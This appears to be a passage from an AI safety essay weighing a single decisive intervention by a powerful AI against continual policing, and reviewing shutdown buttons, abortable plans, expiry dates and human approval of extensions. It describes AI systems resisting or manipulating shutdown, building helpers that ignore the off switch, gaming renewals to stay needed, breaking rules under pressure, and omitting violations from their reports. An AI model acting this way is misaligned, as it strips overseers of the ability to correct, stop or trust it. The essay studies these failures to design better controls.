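One mistaken inspection does much less harm than one mistaken decisive act, and people can correct a guard that closes the wrong laboratory. But a single missed dangerous project could end the world under either method, so people may not get the chance to correct a guard that misses one. To match a decisive act that is 95% reliable, a guard could have no more than about a 1 in 2,000 chance of a fatal miss in each of the 100 periods.

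The best argument for the decisive act is that it could require people to trust a very powerful AI for only a short time. Suppose an AI that polices continually has a 0.5% chance per period of having its goals corrupted or being seized by somebody. The chance that this happens at least once in 100 periods is about 39%. A single act could be fifty times as risky as one period of policing, a 25% chance, and still carry less total risk of this kind.

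A single decisive intervention limits mission creep only if the AI loses its power afterward. An AI that can disable every rival project still has that ability after using it, and its users may find new reasons to keep that ability. The intervention may also have removed the only other AIs that could have restrained it. An AI that stands guard through continual small interventions keeps its power for longer, but it leaves laboratories, companies and governments more or less intact, and they might be able to resist if it went too far.

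The case for one decisive intervention depends on the AI stopping afterward, while the case for continual small ones depends on people being able to stop the AI. Designers can try to meet these conditions in several ways.

### A goal of switching itself off

The simplest idea is to make shutdown part of the AI's job. Designers could tell it to perform the act and then turn itself off, or reward it for being off whenever its operators press a button.

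Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, explains why the button is hard to get right. Suppose the AI scores points for filling a cauldron while the button is unpressed, and for being suspended once somebody presses it. If the definition of "suspended" has a gap, the AI might satisfy it while a helper program keeps filling the cauldron. Even with a perfect definition, the AI would try to get people to press the button if being suspended were the easier way to score, and would otherwise try to stop them from pressing it.

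Designers could remove this motive by adjusting the scores so that the AI always expects to do equally well whether or not the button is pressed. Soares points out that the AI would then act as if nobody would ever press the button. It wouldn't tamper with the button, but it would be willing to accept an update that deleted the button's code as useless, or to build helpers that ignored the button. In 2017 he reported that nobody had found a method that let people switch between the two goals, gave the AI no reason to interfere, and made it protect the button from accidents.

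A planned shutdown after the act avoids some of this, since nobody has to switch the AI off. But it brings back the problem that the AI can never be certain enough. With only one chance to act before it shuts down, the AI has more reason to make the act too broad. If its goal is to *stay* off, it might also take drastic precautions against anyone turning it on again. And it could leave behind an automated guard that continues the job.

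### Plans that people can abort

Yudkowsky proposed an abort button that stops everything the AI has set in motion. If the AI is building tiny machines when somebody presses the button, the machines must switch off too. He calls a plan "abortable" if people can, at any time, convert it fairly quickly into one with low impact.

A strict version of this rule would exclude many decisive acts. If an AI burned half the world's GPUs, for example, aborting the plan afterward would not bring them back. To keep the act abortable, the AI would have to make it reversible, perhaps by locking the chips so that people could unlock them later. But rivals might also find a way to unlock them, so the AI would have to keep watching for that. Making the act safer to interrupt could therefore turn it into continual policing.

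Policing is easier to stop between inspections, when little is in progress, but stopping it leaves the world unprotected. People who suspected that the guard had gone too far might therefore be afraid to shut it down, especially if it were their only source of information about the danger.

Mateusz argues in *Bounded AI might be viable* that the larger an AI's possible effects, the stronger the assurance people need that they can interrupt it. The approach assumes that people will notice harmful effects before they become unacceptable and will still be able to prevent them. A fast, decisive act could violate this assumption by ending before anyone understands it, and slow policing could violate it if no single month looks bad enough to justify an emergency response.

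### Expiry dates

An expiry date makes the guard stop unless somebody renews it, instead of continuing until somebody stops it.

Congress set Section 215 to expire at the end of 2005, then extended it repeatedly until it lapsed in March 2020. The public learned in 2013 that telephone records were being collected under it, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden rather than from the repeated renewals. Congress ended the collection two years later, when the law was again due to expire, so the deadline was useful only once people knew what they were renewing.

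A protective AI's expiry date would be even harder to enforce. The danger might be at its worst on the day the order ran out, and people would then almost certainly renew the order. An AI that planned across several orders might secure renewals by dealing with each threat just well enough to remain necessary. It would have less reason to do this if it planned for one order at a time.

When the order expires, the access that came with it should end too. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes incidents in which authority outlasted its purpose. These might not have happened if the permissions had expired with the task. For a decisive act, a deadline limits how long the AI can keep checking its work, but it may rush the AI into acting before it is ready. Ending a long period of guarding can itself become a dangerous decisive act, as with the AI Nanny's handover after 200 years.

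### Fresh approval for each extension

The last safeguard is to require human approval for every extension of the job, either on a fixed date or before the AI starts anything new. The results from Qu and colleagues are encouraging because the product that asked before continuing overstepped much less often than the others.

How users respond to an agent affects how often it breaks the rules. Lee and colleagues tested three openly available models with several kinds of simulated user. Agents under pressure to finish broke the rules in 68.8% of runs when they worked alone. With a user who told them to carry on and expressed trust in them, the rate was 65.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. With a user who asked why they were confident in what they had just done, the rate fell to 41.7%, close to the 38.9% for agents without the added pressure. This user approved the next step as soon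 as the agent answered, so having to give reasons was enough to lower the rate.

Human review might not be enough with a protective superintelligence, which could give excellent reasons for almost anything. Arbital lists two problems with having an AI question its users: choosing what to ask about, and keeping the AI from manipulating the people who answer. The AI's account of its own work may also be incomplete. In *Unfinished-Bench*, agents that committed a violation often left it out of their final reports. Reviewers would need their own sources of information and would sometimes need to refuse.

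The people giving approval would also have to keep paying attention for as long as the guard operated. Letting the AI predict their answers, as Christiano preferred, would remove the independent check that approval is supposed to provide. With a single act, people could spend months on each approval, but refusing an extension after the act is over can't undo it.

Reviewers of a guard would also need to know what they were comparing each request with. In the example of gradual growth, they would be deciding in period 44 whether to approve an impact of 1.9, barely more than in the previous period. If the request also had to state the total impact since the AI was first switched on, they would see about 62, more than the impact of the decisive act they had chosen to avoid.
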